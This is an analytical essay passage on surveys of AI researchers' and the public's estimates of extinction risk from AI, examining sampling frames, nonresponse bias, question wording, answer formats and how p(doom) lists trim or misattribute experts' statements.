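Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that the six venues exclude the main conferences on AI and ethics, FAccT and AIES. Her objection is to the sampling frame, so a higher response rate would not answer it. Grace and colleagues did check whether the choice of venue matters. They surveyed only NeurIPS and ICML authors in 2022, and when they added four venues in 2023, the new group's opinions closely resembled those of the original group. But all four venues publish mainly technical work, so we can infer little from this about researchers who study discrimination or surveillance, and who may regard extinction as a distraction. The survey also excluded anyone at a company who had published nothing in the six venues that year.

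Whether the omission is a flaw depends on how the sampling frame is described. "Authors at leading machine-learning venues" is accurate, but "AI experts" is broader, and Mitchell is right that it should include people like her.

She was in fact on the list, but ignored the invitation because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She guessed that busy senior people would do the same and leave the survey to junior ones. Grace and colleagues' data support her guess, since authors with at least 1,000 citations were only 69 percent as likely to take part as the average invitee. Their lower response rate seems to have had little effect on the headline result. When asked about long-run impact, 57.8 percent of all respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, as did 59 percent of those with 1,000 citations or more.

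Time in the field made more difference. The share who gave at least 5 percent was 51.4 percent among people who had worked in their current field for at least ten years and 48 percent among those with at least twenty, so the median in the latter group was just under 5 percent. Grace and colleagues say that seniority had little effect, which is fair for citations but slightly understates the effect of experience.

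### Did worried researchers reply more often?

Critics mainly suspect that people who fear AI were more willing to answer the survey. If many sceptics declined to take part, as Thomas Dietterich did, the survey overstates concern. The data do include answers from at least one critic, Tim van Erven.

Other critics object that AI Impacts has received funding from backers of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement's influence, told Scientific American that some people in AI are uncomfortable with its focus on existential risk. Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that such work is easy to fund, so there is little incentive to please anyone. She adds that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on payments to reduce nonresponse bias and then reintroduce the bias to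 please a funder. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of bad faith, but funding could still affect who responds if sceptics recognise the organisation's name and delete the email. In 2022 Grace tried invitations with different logos, including none, and the early response rate was 8 or 9 percent for every version. She doesn't present this as a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time.

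#### Dropouts and non-respondents

Grace's reply about dropouts is much stronger. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95 percent reached the end, and on average 96 percent of those who saw a given question answered it. She calculates that in a worst case, where the least concerned 5 percent left early and another 5 percent skipped the extinction question, the median would still be 5 percent.

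The 492 people who opened the survey and answered nothing are a bigger group. They could see at most three pages of questions, and only the third mentioned extinction. Even if, implausibly, all of them would have given less than 5 percent to an extremely bad outcome, the share giving at least 5 percent among everyone who opened the survey would be about 49 percent instead of 57.8 percent, and the median would be just below 5 percent.

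Roughly 15,200 people with working addresses never opened the survey. The team looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66 percent as common. Neither gap could have changed the median much, because industry and academic respondents both gave a median of 5 percent for extinction, and women, who generally expected less extreme outcomes in both directions, made up only about a tenth of either sample. Researchers in Asia were also less likely to reply. Respondents who had studied there gave a median of 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for those from Europe and North America, so correcting that imbalance would slightly raise the measured level of concern.

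These comparisons cover only traits that can be looked up. Two academics of the same age, sex and citation count may still differ in whether they think the subject is nonsense, and no public record shows that. In 2024 Grace gave people who declined the survey a link where they could explain why. Only 12 people out of tens of thousands used it, and two of them objected to the consequences they expected from such research, including attention going to long-term risks at the expense of systemic problems. Grace says this could imply that something like 10 percent of non-respondents stay away because of their opinions, though she doubts the figure is so high. Twelve volunteers can't establish that figure, but if it were correct, and all of those people would have answered below 5 percent while the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the 57.8 percent would fall to about 53.

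#### The people who had barely thought about it

In Grace's best-known check, mentioned earlier, the median stays at 5 percent among respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines.

This rules out the simplest version of the critics' argument, that campaigners and safety researchers answered the survey in large numbers and raised the median. It also makes it unlikely that many of the remaining respondents recognised Grace's name or guessed what the survey would ask.

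The check can't rule out selection among people who had given the subject little thought. A researcher with no settled views may still respond to an email about "the future of AI progress" because she expects progress to be dramatic, and people who expect dramatic change may give higher probabilities to disaster. An equally uninformed colleague who thinks such speculation is silly deletes the email, so he is missing from the low-thought group. The check also excludes the group that informed sceptics like Dietterich belong to, so it cannot show how many of them are missing.

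Grace also argues that the AI safety community must be a small part of the sample, since only 10.3 percent of respondents had given the subject "a great deal" of thought. That figure is a sensible upper limit on the share who work on AI safety professionally. But according to the paper's appendix, 1,113 respondents, about 40 percent, had thought about it either "a lot" or "a great deal". Their median estimate of the probability of extinction was 9 percent.

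One table in that appendix reports that 71 percent of these more thoughtful respondents gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10 percent chance, compared with 34 percent of those who had thought little. Another table reports a median of 5 percent on the same question for people who had "thought more". If both tables define the group in the same way, they can't both be right, so the 71 percent figure is best left unquoted.

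#### How much bias would it take?

A short calculation shows how far nonresponse could distort the result. Let s be the share of all invited researchers who would give catastrophe at least 5 percent, and suppose that these people reply r times as often as the rest. Their share among respondents, p, is

p = rs / (rs + 1 − s)

Solving for the true share gives

s = p / (p + r(1 − p))

When half of respondents say "at least 5 percent", p is one half and the formula simplifies to s = 1/(1 + r). If concerned researchers reply twice as often as others, r is 2 and the true share is one third. With an overall response rate of 15 percent, each value of r also implies a reply rate for each group.

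| r | True share, if half of respondents say at least 5% | Reply rate, concerned | Reply rate, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 15% | 15% |
| 1.5 | 40% | 19% | 13% |
| 2 | 33% | 23% | 11% |
| 3 | 25% | 30% | 10% |
| 9 | 10% | 75% | 8% |

A median of 5 percent means that at least half of respondents said 5 percent or more. In the long-run question, 57.8 percent did. If r is 2, the true share is 41 percent. The median drops below 5 percent once r passes about 1.4.

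So the exact headline, "the median researcher says 5 percent," could easily be false. Reply rates of 19 and 13 percent would be enough to make it so, and a gap of that size would hardly be surprising in an email survey. The weaker claim that a substantial minority of AI researchers take the risk seriously is much harder to overturn. For the true share to be only 10 percent, three-quarters of all concerned researchers would have had to answer an unsolicited email that didn't mention their concern. The weaker claim is enough for Grace's purpose, which is to refute the idea that nobody in AI is worried.

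The bias could also run the other way. If concerned researchers replied half as often as others, the true share would be two-thirds. To narrow the range, Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 and seeing whether the extra respondents give different answers. If the median held steady as the response rate rose, much less doubt would remain.

### Samples selected for concern

For some samples there is no need to speculate about r, because concern about AI is more or less what brought the respondents together.

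| Respondents | Number | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (main wording) | 1,321 | 5% |
| Existential security summit, 2026 | 59 | 25% |
| 2021 survey, named an employer other than MIRI | 22 | 26% |
| 2021 survey, named no employer | 17 | 35% |
| 2021 survey, named MIRI | 5 | 70% |
| Harvard audience before the talk, 2026 | 89 | 40–60% |
| Same audience afterwards | 89 | 60–80% |

The 59 people in the second row attended the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in the field, and agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. They estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 from any cause. Their mean estimate was 34 percent. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, so the lowest equalled the median among AI researchers. The organisers acknowledged that the sample probably leans towards people who already think these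 risks deserve dedicated attention.

One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a cluster of ideas, circulated memos by central figures in that cluster, and then presented the poll as the view of the field's leaders. An organiser accepted that the event selected for interest in existential risk, but thought the memos had less influence because many attendees had probably answered before reading them. Other commenters doubted that the guest list fairly represented the more pessimistic camps, such as campaigners for a pause. The poll's 25 percent may therefore be too low for the safety community as a whole, though it is far above the figure for AI researchers.

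A few respondents from one organisation can shift a survey's average, as they did in the 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI risk. Five respondents named as their employer the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers are known for pessimism about AI. According to *existential risk from ai survey results*, these five put the chance of a drastically less valuable future at 80 percent on average, compared with 27.8 percent for people who named another organisation. They made up about a ninth of the sample, and without them the overall mean would fall from about 40 percent to 35. Some of the 17 people who named no employer may also have worked at MIRI.

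A 2020 survey of a similar population found a median of 10 percent for existential catastrophe due to AI. Among respondents who named an employer, MIRI staff made up about 2 percent in 2020 and 19 percent in 2021. This change explains at most part of the difference between the surveys' results, because the 2021 median was 26 percent even among people who named other organisations. The person who ran the 2021 survey also worked at MIRI and had publicly expressed high estimates, which may have attracted like-minded respondents or influenced people to give higher answers. The two surveys also differed in wording and answer format.

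The Harvard figures come from a March 2026 talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both before and after the talk. The question used AI Impacts' wording but added the assumption that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which probably raised the answers.

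The median rose from 50 percent before the event to 70 percent after it. People chose from ranges, and these figures are midpoints, so the 20-point rise means only that the middle response moved from the 40–60 range to the next one. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of the audience did not change their answer.

The headline "A Harvard survey puts the risk at 70 percent" would be misleading. Of the 89 respondents, eight were faculty or academic researchers and 13 were retired. Ten rated their own prior exposure to the arguments as "expert level". After hearing Soares, none of them raised their estimate and two lowered it.

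## Wording the question and choosing the answer format

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a question's wording, order or answer format rather than its substance. Researchers can measure one by giving two versions of a question to similar groups and comparing the answers. In studies of AI and extinction, some framing effects change answers by a few percentage points, but one changes them by a factor of several hundred thousand.

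### Percentages and "1 in X"

The Forecasting Research Institute found the largest effect in a public survey it ran alongside the XPT. The 912 respondents were college graduates, largely from the UK and the US according to Williams, who co-wrote a summary of the results. They first answered in percentages, and their medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. The researchers then showed the same people ten events with known probabilities and asked them to fill in the X in "a 1 in X chance". The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

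| Median estimate for 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The fall from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million therefore concerns extinction from any cause, and it would be a mistake to quote it as a change in the estimated risk from AI.

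Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, offered an explanation in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He thinks people who give a small percentage often don't know the difference between 2 percent and 1 in 300,000. Someone who finds extinction extremely unlikely may type a small whole number without meaning a chance as high as 1 in 20 or even 1 in 50. If he is right, the examples helped people say what they already meant.

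The examples may also have pulled the answers down. The median of 1 in 15 million is close to the odds listed for a newborn becoming president. When the researchers later removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest probability still on it. Karger thinks these people may be badly calibrated, or may just be trying to say that the risk is very low. In the second case, the number they choose depends mostly on which examples are listed.

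A comparison with supernovae gives another reason to doubt that the lower figures are the public's real estimates. *The Improbability Scale*, a proposal for describing rare events, lists the yearly chance of a supernova close enough to have significant biological effects on Earth. Over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, that chance comes to about 1 in 8 million, which is about twice the median respondent's estimate for extinction from all causes combined, including nuclear war, pandemics and AI. The two numbers don't strictly contradict each other, since a supernova might not kill everyone, but few people would stand by both after seeing them together.

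The follow-up also changed both the answer format and the examples, so it can't show which mattered. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* suggested a way to separate their effects. One group would see the same rare events written as percentages, with lightning at 0.0003 percent. Another would answer in the "1 in X" format after seeing only fairly common events, such as a die landing on five.

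#### Would AI researchers do the same?

Karger said in 2024 that the institute had not yet tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect in both groups, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that a smaller effect could still transform the debate, for example if the change of format lowered experts' answers by a factor of 10,000 instead of 600,000.

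Katja Grace defends her survey against this possibility in the AI Impacts FAQ. She argues that someone whose real guess is 0.0001 percent, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1. It's hard to see why that person would enter 5. The public survey appears to conflict with this argument, because at least half of its respondents first put extinction from any cause at 5 percent or more, and at least half later put it at 1 in 15 million or less. In principle, these could be almost entirely different people, if the lower half dropped to tiny numbers and the upper half kept their original answers. Checking this would require each person's two answers, not just the medians.

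Grace also argues that if an answer of 5 percent really means one in a million, it is unclear what the many answers of 10 or 50 percent mean. On each version of the extinction question, at least 41 percent of researchers answered 10 percent or more. If everyone who answered below 10 percent meant one in a million, the median would fall sharply, but those researchers would still see a large risk. A format effect of this kind would therefore cast more doubt on the 5 percent headline figure than on the claim that many researchers are worried.

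She adds that people who have thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines give similar or somewhat higher numbers, even though they have had more chance to compare the risk with other rare events. This is weaker evidence, because people who think a risk is large have more reason to keep thinking about it.

Grace also points out that, as far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once, and that nobody has shown the lower answers to be more reliable. In their paper, Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect "might apply at some scale" to AI researchers, though expertise and quantitative training might reduce it. That seems right. One experiment on the public doesn't justify dividing the AI researchers' 5 percent by a correction factor, but it is a good reason to run the same experiment on AI researchers. This would take little extra work because AI Impacts already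 assigns different versions of its questions at random.

### Changes in wording

The randomly assigned versions of AI Impacts' extinction question had much smaller effects. The median answer was 5 percent when the cause given was "future AI advances" and 10 percent when it was the narrower "human inability to control" AI.

The result is incoherent at the level of the group, even though no respondent saw both versions. Suppose every researcher would give the narrow event a probability no higher than the broad one. Then everyone who would answer at least 10 percent to the narrow question would also answer at least 10 percent to the broad one. The same holds for any other threshold, so the median for the broad question can't be lower. Because AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, each group represents the whole population of respondents, and the reversed medians imply that some researchers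 would contradict themselves if they saw both questions.

The median can double even when few respondents answer differently. About 51 percent of those who saw the control wording answered 10 percent or more, compared with between 41 and 50 percent of those who saw the broad wording, a gap of at most about ten percentage points. The median doubled because people favour round numbers, so the middle answer only had to move from one popular number to the next. A plausible reason is that naming a specific route to disaster helps people imagine it, while "future AI advances" leaves them to think of one themselves.

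This complicates one of Grace's arguments. She reasons that if some people give at least a 5 percent chance to a catastrophe at any time, others give at least 5 percent to one within a century, and others give at least 5 percent to one from a specific cause, then the whole group must think the total risk is at least 5 percent. That would follow if people always answered consistently, since a broad event is at least as likely as any narrower event it includes, but the control wording shows that they don't always do so. Her conclusion doesn't depend on this argument, though, because the broad question and the century version each had a median of 5 percent.

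#### All tasks and all occupations

A much larger gap appears in the same researchers' forecasts of when AI will overtake people. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Yet the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of machines reaching the task milestone by 2047 and the occupation milestone only by 2116. The gap exceeded 60 years in each of the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys.

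Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ, and they don't attribute the whole difference to the choice of noun. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who answered about occupations had first considered when AI would replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a difficult example may make full automation seem more distant. Some respondents may also have imagined that occupations involve physical work and tasks don't. Others may have given the date when they expected employers to replace people, although both questions told them to think of "feasibility, not adoption".

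The data fit all of these explanations because the two sets of questions differed in several ways at once. A journalist could accurately report that AI researchers expect machines to surpass humans at everything by 2047, or that they expect human workers to keep an advantage somewhere until the next century, and the two reports would give readers opposite impressions.

#### Giving a year or giving a probability

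The answer format can change a forecast even when the definition of the milestone stays the same. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents give the year by which they think a milestone has a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of having happened. In the fixed-years format, they give the chance that it will happen within 10, 20 or 50 years. Both formats ask for points on the same curve, so the results should agree. In the 2023 survey, respondents who named years gave machines a 50 percent chance of beating humans at every task within 17 years, while those who named probabilities gave the same chance within 34 years. Only the first group therefore thought the milestone more likely than not within 20 years.

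*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, found framing effects of this kind in every prediction question and in the pilot studies. AI Impacts gives the two formats equal weight, so the date of 2047 combines answers from both. Averaging stops the result from depending entirely on one format, but it can't remove the error. If one format is right and the other is badly wrong, the average will be wrong too, and nobody knows which format is more accurate.

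AI Impacts asked researchers to estimate extinction risk only as a probability. Its survey therefore can't show how their answers would change if they were asked to name the year by which the chance of extinction reaches 5 percent, with "never" as a possible answer.

### Open and closed questions

In a closed question, the researcher names the outcome and respondents judge it, whereas in an open question respondents must think of the outcome themselves. The UCL-led survey used an open question, and its results look very different from those of AI Impacts.

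*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,718 answers, collected in June and July 2024, to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and the effect on jobs (7.1 percent). Existential risk accounted for 3.4 percent. Alignment and control came up in 4 percent of answers, and disempowerment in 1 percent. Together, these last three groups make up at most 8.4 percent of answers, and less if any answer fell into more than one group.

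The 3 percent figure need not contradict the AI Impacts median of 5 percent. The median is a probability that researchers assign to extinction, while the 3 percent is the share of researchers who name it as their greatest worry. Every researcher could in theory put extinction at 5 percent without anyone naming it. The median researcher gives extinction a 5 percent chance at an unspecified date, and could easily choose a different worry when allowed to name only one.

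The AI Impacts survey contains evidence that the two results are compatible. In it, 1,345 of its respondents rated how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserve over the next 30 years. The top two were false information, which 86 percent said deserves substantial or extreme concern, and manipulation of public opinion, at 79 percent. So the researchers whose median estimate for the probability of extinction was 5 percent also worried a great deal about the nearer-term problems that rank high in the UCL survey. Grace says that, anecdotally, AI researchers commonly express more concern about issues other than extinction.

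O'Donovan and colleagues go further and object to asking for probabilities at all. They argue that doing so treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, reveals little about their uncertainty and leaves no room for them to describe the risk in another way. The last point is a good one, because someone who regards extinction as a silly topic cannot say so in a box that accepts only numbers, and asking the question suggests that the outcome deserves a number.

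But an open question has the opposite weakness. It measures what comes to mind first, so people may leave out worries they hold. Their answers also depend on what they expect AI to become. About 5 percent of the researchers who considered artificial general intelligence inevitable named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who did not. The UCL data count strongly against any claim that extinction is AI researchers' main concern. They can't show how likely researchers think extinction is, because the team asked about worries, not probabilities.

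A single survey could resolve much of this by asking the open question first and the probability question afterwards. Analysts could then see how likely the people who named misinformation think extinction is. Asking about extinction first would put it in people's minds before they answered the open question.

### Questions with a fixed set of scenarios

Closed questions can also distort answers by leaving out options. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. One of its questions described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, but had no option for "none of these" or for progress slower than the slow scenario.

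The slow scenario was fairly ambitious. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person around eight hours. It can also write a three-minute song that listeners judge to be as good as one from a major label, and book a week-long family holiday. Household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes.

A critic argued in November 2025 that the question was badly biased because its lowest option, labelled "slow", listed large advances. The critic put the chance of such capabilities by 2030 below 0.1 percent and thought the lowest option should describe stagnation or modest improvement. The institute's "slow" label might lead people to treat large advances as the least that could happen.

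One of the report's authors replied that the question asked which scenario would *best match* reality, so someone who expects stagnation can choose "slow", the closest of the three. He said that the question wasn't meant to cover extreme possibilities, that extra scenarios would lengthen an already demanding survey, and that other LEAP questions covered a wider range. Some respondents had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario. He agreed that the institute should have included "best match" when it presented the results.

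The reply answers the logical objection, since "slow" should be read as "closest to this description, including anything slower", which gives every possible future a place. It doesn't answer the psychological objection that people may still take their sense of normal progress from the labels. The author called the panel sophisticated enough to understand the instruction, which may be true, but people can understand an instruction and still be anchored by the labels. Giving a random half of the panel a fourth scenario with very little progress would test this. If the share choosing "rapid" stayed the same, the critic's objection would be much weaker.

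#### A share of votes reported as a probability

The same question had a more serious fault. It asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose "rapid" when they looked back in 2030, but the institute announced that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. A predicted share of votes isn't a probability, just as a forecast that a candidate will get 55 percent of the vote doesn't mean she has a 55 percent chance of winning.

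Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 20 percent likely. If it happens, she expects 90 percent of the panel to recognise it. If it doesn't, she expects 10 percent to choose "rapid" anyway. The average share she should expect is

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%

The institute scored answers by squared error, which rewards reporting this average, so her best answer is 26 percent. If it had used absolute error, her best answer would be 10 percent. Neither answer is the 20 percent that a reader would want to know. Most respondents probably did not make this calculation, and one superforecaster on the panel said he had misread the question. The published 23 percent may therefore mix several kinds of answer.

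The institute chose this design because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI progressed. A direct question would then have no agreed answer, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. The institute also maintained that the error had no large effect on its report, which had several other findings. After the criticism, it corrected the report and the announcement, which now state that the average expert expects 23 percent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. A critic who had helped identify the problem recommended asking experts for both their own probability and their prediction of the panel's vote. The institute could then score the predictions and still report the answer that most readers care about.

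### Finding the problems before the survey goes out

The easiest precaution is to watch people answer the questions in a pilot. AI Impacts asked test respondents to take its survey while talking aloud about what they thought each question meant and how they were reaching an answer. This can reveal that someone is forecasting adoption when the question is about feasibility, or forecasting votes when the researcher wants a probability. Finding a misreading doesn't guarantee that it can be fixed. Grace and colleagues suspected from their own testing that people read the questions about tasks and occupations in unintended ways, and the gap between the two sets of answers remains. Still, it is far better to discover a misreading with ten volunteers than with several hundred experts. The LEAP team had to drop a question about students' use of AI because so many respondents had misinterpreted it.

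Randomly assigning respondents to different versions of a question reveals problems they don't notice in their own answers. This is most informative when the versions differ in only one respect, as with AI Impacts' extinction questions, and least informative when several things change together, as with the questions about tasks and occupations. The AI Impacts survey gave each participant either fixed years or fixed probabilities throughout, which avoids confusing people. Comparing versions shows how much the answers depend on the way the question is asked, but not which version is correct, so a careful report gives the result for each.

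Respondents also need to know what the numbers mean. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, explained the scale in its introduction before asking for forecasts. For example, it defined 50 percent as equally likely and unlikely, and 0 percent as certain not to happen. These definitions make respondents less likely to enter 0 when they mean "very unlikely", but don't help them choose between 1 percent and 1 in 100,000.

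Finding a better scale is difficult. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes two methods that worked poorly with doctors estimating probabilities for patients with oesophageal cancer. For the first, the doctors marked their answers on a line labelled only 0, 0.5 and 1. They were uncomfortable with how little it gave them to go by, and they seemed to space their marks to look neat. For the second, they had to imagine a hundred similar patients, which they struggled to do because the disease is rare in the Netherlands. This method would be even harder to use for extinction, since a researcher would have to imagine a hundred civilizations building advanced AI.

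A scale with reference events gives people more help. *The Improbability Scale* converts a probability p into a score:

IS = −log₁₀(p)

On the logarithmic scale, each additional point means an event is ten times less likely. Rolling a seven with two dice scores 0.8, and being struck by lightning in a given year scores 5.4. The public's two medians for extinction from any cause would be 1.3 and 7.2, so both fit on a line from 0 to 10. An ordinary line from 0 to 100 percent squeezes everything below 1 percent into its first hundredth, while the logarithmic line squeezes everything between 10 and 100 percent into its first tenth. Neither is neutral, and the public survey suggests that people take hints from the range they see. A researcher who uses reference events should therefore include both common and rare ones, and give different lists to different random groups.

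Researchers can also test the formats on questions with known answers. Karger's example is the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, which can be checked against official statistics. If one format produces more accurate answers, researchers have a reason to prefer it for questions about extinction too. The institute named better methods for low-probability forecasts as a research priority in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. In 2024 Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that an experiment led by Pavel Atanasov was finding some formats more accurate than others, although it had collected forecasts from only a few hundred people. A format that works for bee stings may not work for extinction, because people have no experience of extinction to draw on. Even so, these tests would give researchers some reason to choose between 2 percent and 1 in 30 million.

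## Collecting public statements without distorting them

People who compile expert opinion from interviews, social media posts and open letters can misrepresent someone's view even if they copy every word accurately. One way they do this is quote-mining, which means choosing or trimming quotations so that they support a conclusion their context does not.

Quoting Geoffrey Hinton's most alarming figure on its own is a borderline case of distortion. In a 2024 question-and-answer session, he said he thought the existential risk was "more than 50 percent". *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Nate Soares's co-written book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, ends the quotation there. Hinton immediately added that he doesn't give that figure, because other people think the risk is lower. He said a plausible estimate that allowed for the opinions of everyone he knew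 would be 10 to 20 percent.

The compilers have a partial defence, because they introduce the quotation as Hinton's personal estimate. One reason to prefer personal estimates is that if every expert adjusts towards the others before answering, an average of their answers counts the shared opinion many times. But someone who reads only "more than 50 percent" will assume that Hinton would give a government the same number, and his next sentence suggests otherwise. *Stop talking about p(doom)* identifies the difference between personal estimates and those adjusted for other experts' views as a common source of confusion. Wikipedia's list of p(doom) values includes both of Hinton's figures and labels them.

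A trimmed quotation can still be fair. In a 2011 interview, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, answered a question about human extinction as a result of "badly done AI". *If Anyone Builds It* cut his opening remark that the answer depends on definitions, but kept the question, the period he had in mind (within a year of roughly human-level AI) and his admission that he didn't know: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." Readers who saw the full answer would come to much the same conclusion about Legg's view, which is a good test of whether a cut is fair.

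### Who gets onto a list

A collection of public statements can mislead even if every quotation is complete, because of selection effects. Journalists are more likely to interview people with striking views, who are also more likely to volunteer a number and to have it repeated. In September 2026, for example, a post by a researcher who resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Few people would share a post from a researcher who stayed because the risk seemed small.

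Lists of numerical estimates leave out people who don't give a number. In The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, three of five experts answered no. A compiler can copy Hinton's 10 to 20 percent from the article's introduction into a table of estimates, but a plain "no" doesn't fit in one. Such lists also leave out some people who are worried. If Anyone Builds It quotes warnings without percentages from Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the leading AI textbook, and neither is on Wikipedia's list.

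The formula for nonresponse bias applies here too, but response rates could differ much more. Suppose 20 out of 100 experts are very worried, and a very worried expert is ten times as likely as the others to publish a number. About 71 percent of the published numbers will then come from the 20 very worried experts.

In late 2026, Wikipedia's list included 39 people. Thirteen had an entry of 50 percent or more, and four were below 1 percent. The list also includes journalists and a live streamer, and its editors never presented it as a sample. Averaging its entries and calling the result "what experts think" would be a mistake.

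*Interview Series On Risks From AI* provides a small test of which experts' answers are remembered. The organiser sent experts a fixed set of questions in 2011, and Legg was one of those who replied. The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson put the probability of extinction at 0.01 percent. Richard Carrier, a historian, put the probability of involuntary extinction from badly done AI below 10⁻²⁰, which readers of *All existential risks are of such vastly low probability* criticised as wildly overconfident. Wikipedia's list includes Legg but neither of the others. Legg's later prominence is enough to explain this without deliberate omission.

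### What the lists leave out

PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, publishes one of the most widely used collections. Its *List of p(doom) values* warns that people define doom differently and often give no time horizon, "which makes comparing a bit difficult". It links each percentage to a source, so a careful reader can look up the definition. But the warning doesn't match definitions to numbers, and the 2026 version lacks some earlier notes that did. One earlier version specified that Hinton's figure was for wiping out humanity in the next 20 years, and that Paul Christiano's 50 percent was a cumulative risk on reaching human-level AI. Another said that the figure from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, "specifically means AI takeover". The 2026 version includes comparisons with Russian roulette and a gunshot wound to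 the chest, and ends by asking readers to join the campaign.

Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart that accompanies a book by William Leiss and Richard Smith, sorts people by why they think AI can or can't be controlled. The four groups range from people who think external control is sufficient to people who think alignment is unsolvable. This helps distinguish people who give the same number for opposite reasons. The chart also marks people who lead or co-founded companies that build frontier AI, with a note that the mark isn't an accusation of dishonesty. The weakness of this grouping is that somebody has to assign each person to a group, and a person who thinks the whole question is meaningless doesn't fit any of the four.

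Four entries on Wikipedia's list show how much can get lost on the way to a table.

| Entry | Original statement | Missing from the number |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, about 5–50%, dated 2025 | In 2011, about badly done AI: he didn't know, maybe 5 percent, maybe 50, for extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI | Condition, outcome and period; the date is 14 years out |
| Holden Karnofsky, 10–90% | In 2022: he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of AI takeover below 10 or above 90 percent, supposing that transformative AI arrived very soon | Condition and outcome; the range covers views he found reasonable and isn't his own estimate |
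| Jan Leike, 10–90% | In 2023: an interviewer offered this range for p(doom), and Leike said he would probably give the same one | The interviewer's prompt; neither defined doom in that exchange |
| Yann LeCun, below 0.01% | The cited article contains no original statement | Outcome, period, condition and date |

The date given for Legg appears to be the day an editor looked up the interview. Wikipedia's footnotes supply some of the missing detail, including the passage from Karnofsky, but people who copy the table usually omit the footnotes.

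LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, is the best-known sceptic on these lists, and his number is the hardest to trace. Wikipedia cites TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*, which gives his estimate as "<0.01%, or less likely than an asteroid wiping us out" without quoting him. Someone may have converted the asteroid comparison into a percentage. The TechRadar article refers readers to another list for more estimates, and a newer chart, Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, refers them to PauseAI and Wikipedia. A number that appears on three lists may therefore have only one source, or no traceable source.

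When the Wall Street Journal asked Yann LeCun whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity, he called the idea "complete B.S.", TechSpot reports. In 2026 he said that any guess was a wild one but that doom was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). Longterm Wiki's *Yann LeCun* gives his estimate as "~0%". One commenter on *Transcript and brief response to twitter conversation* checked a claim that LeCun saw "zero threat" and found that the linked post didn't say so. LeCun had called a sudden jump to vastly superhuman AI "utterly impossible", but seemed to regard the wider problem as manageable. He is clearly a sceptic, but there is no good reason to record 0.01 percent as his estimate.

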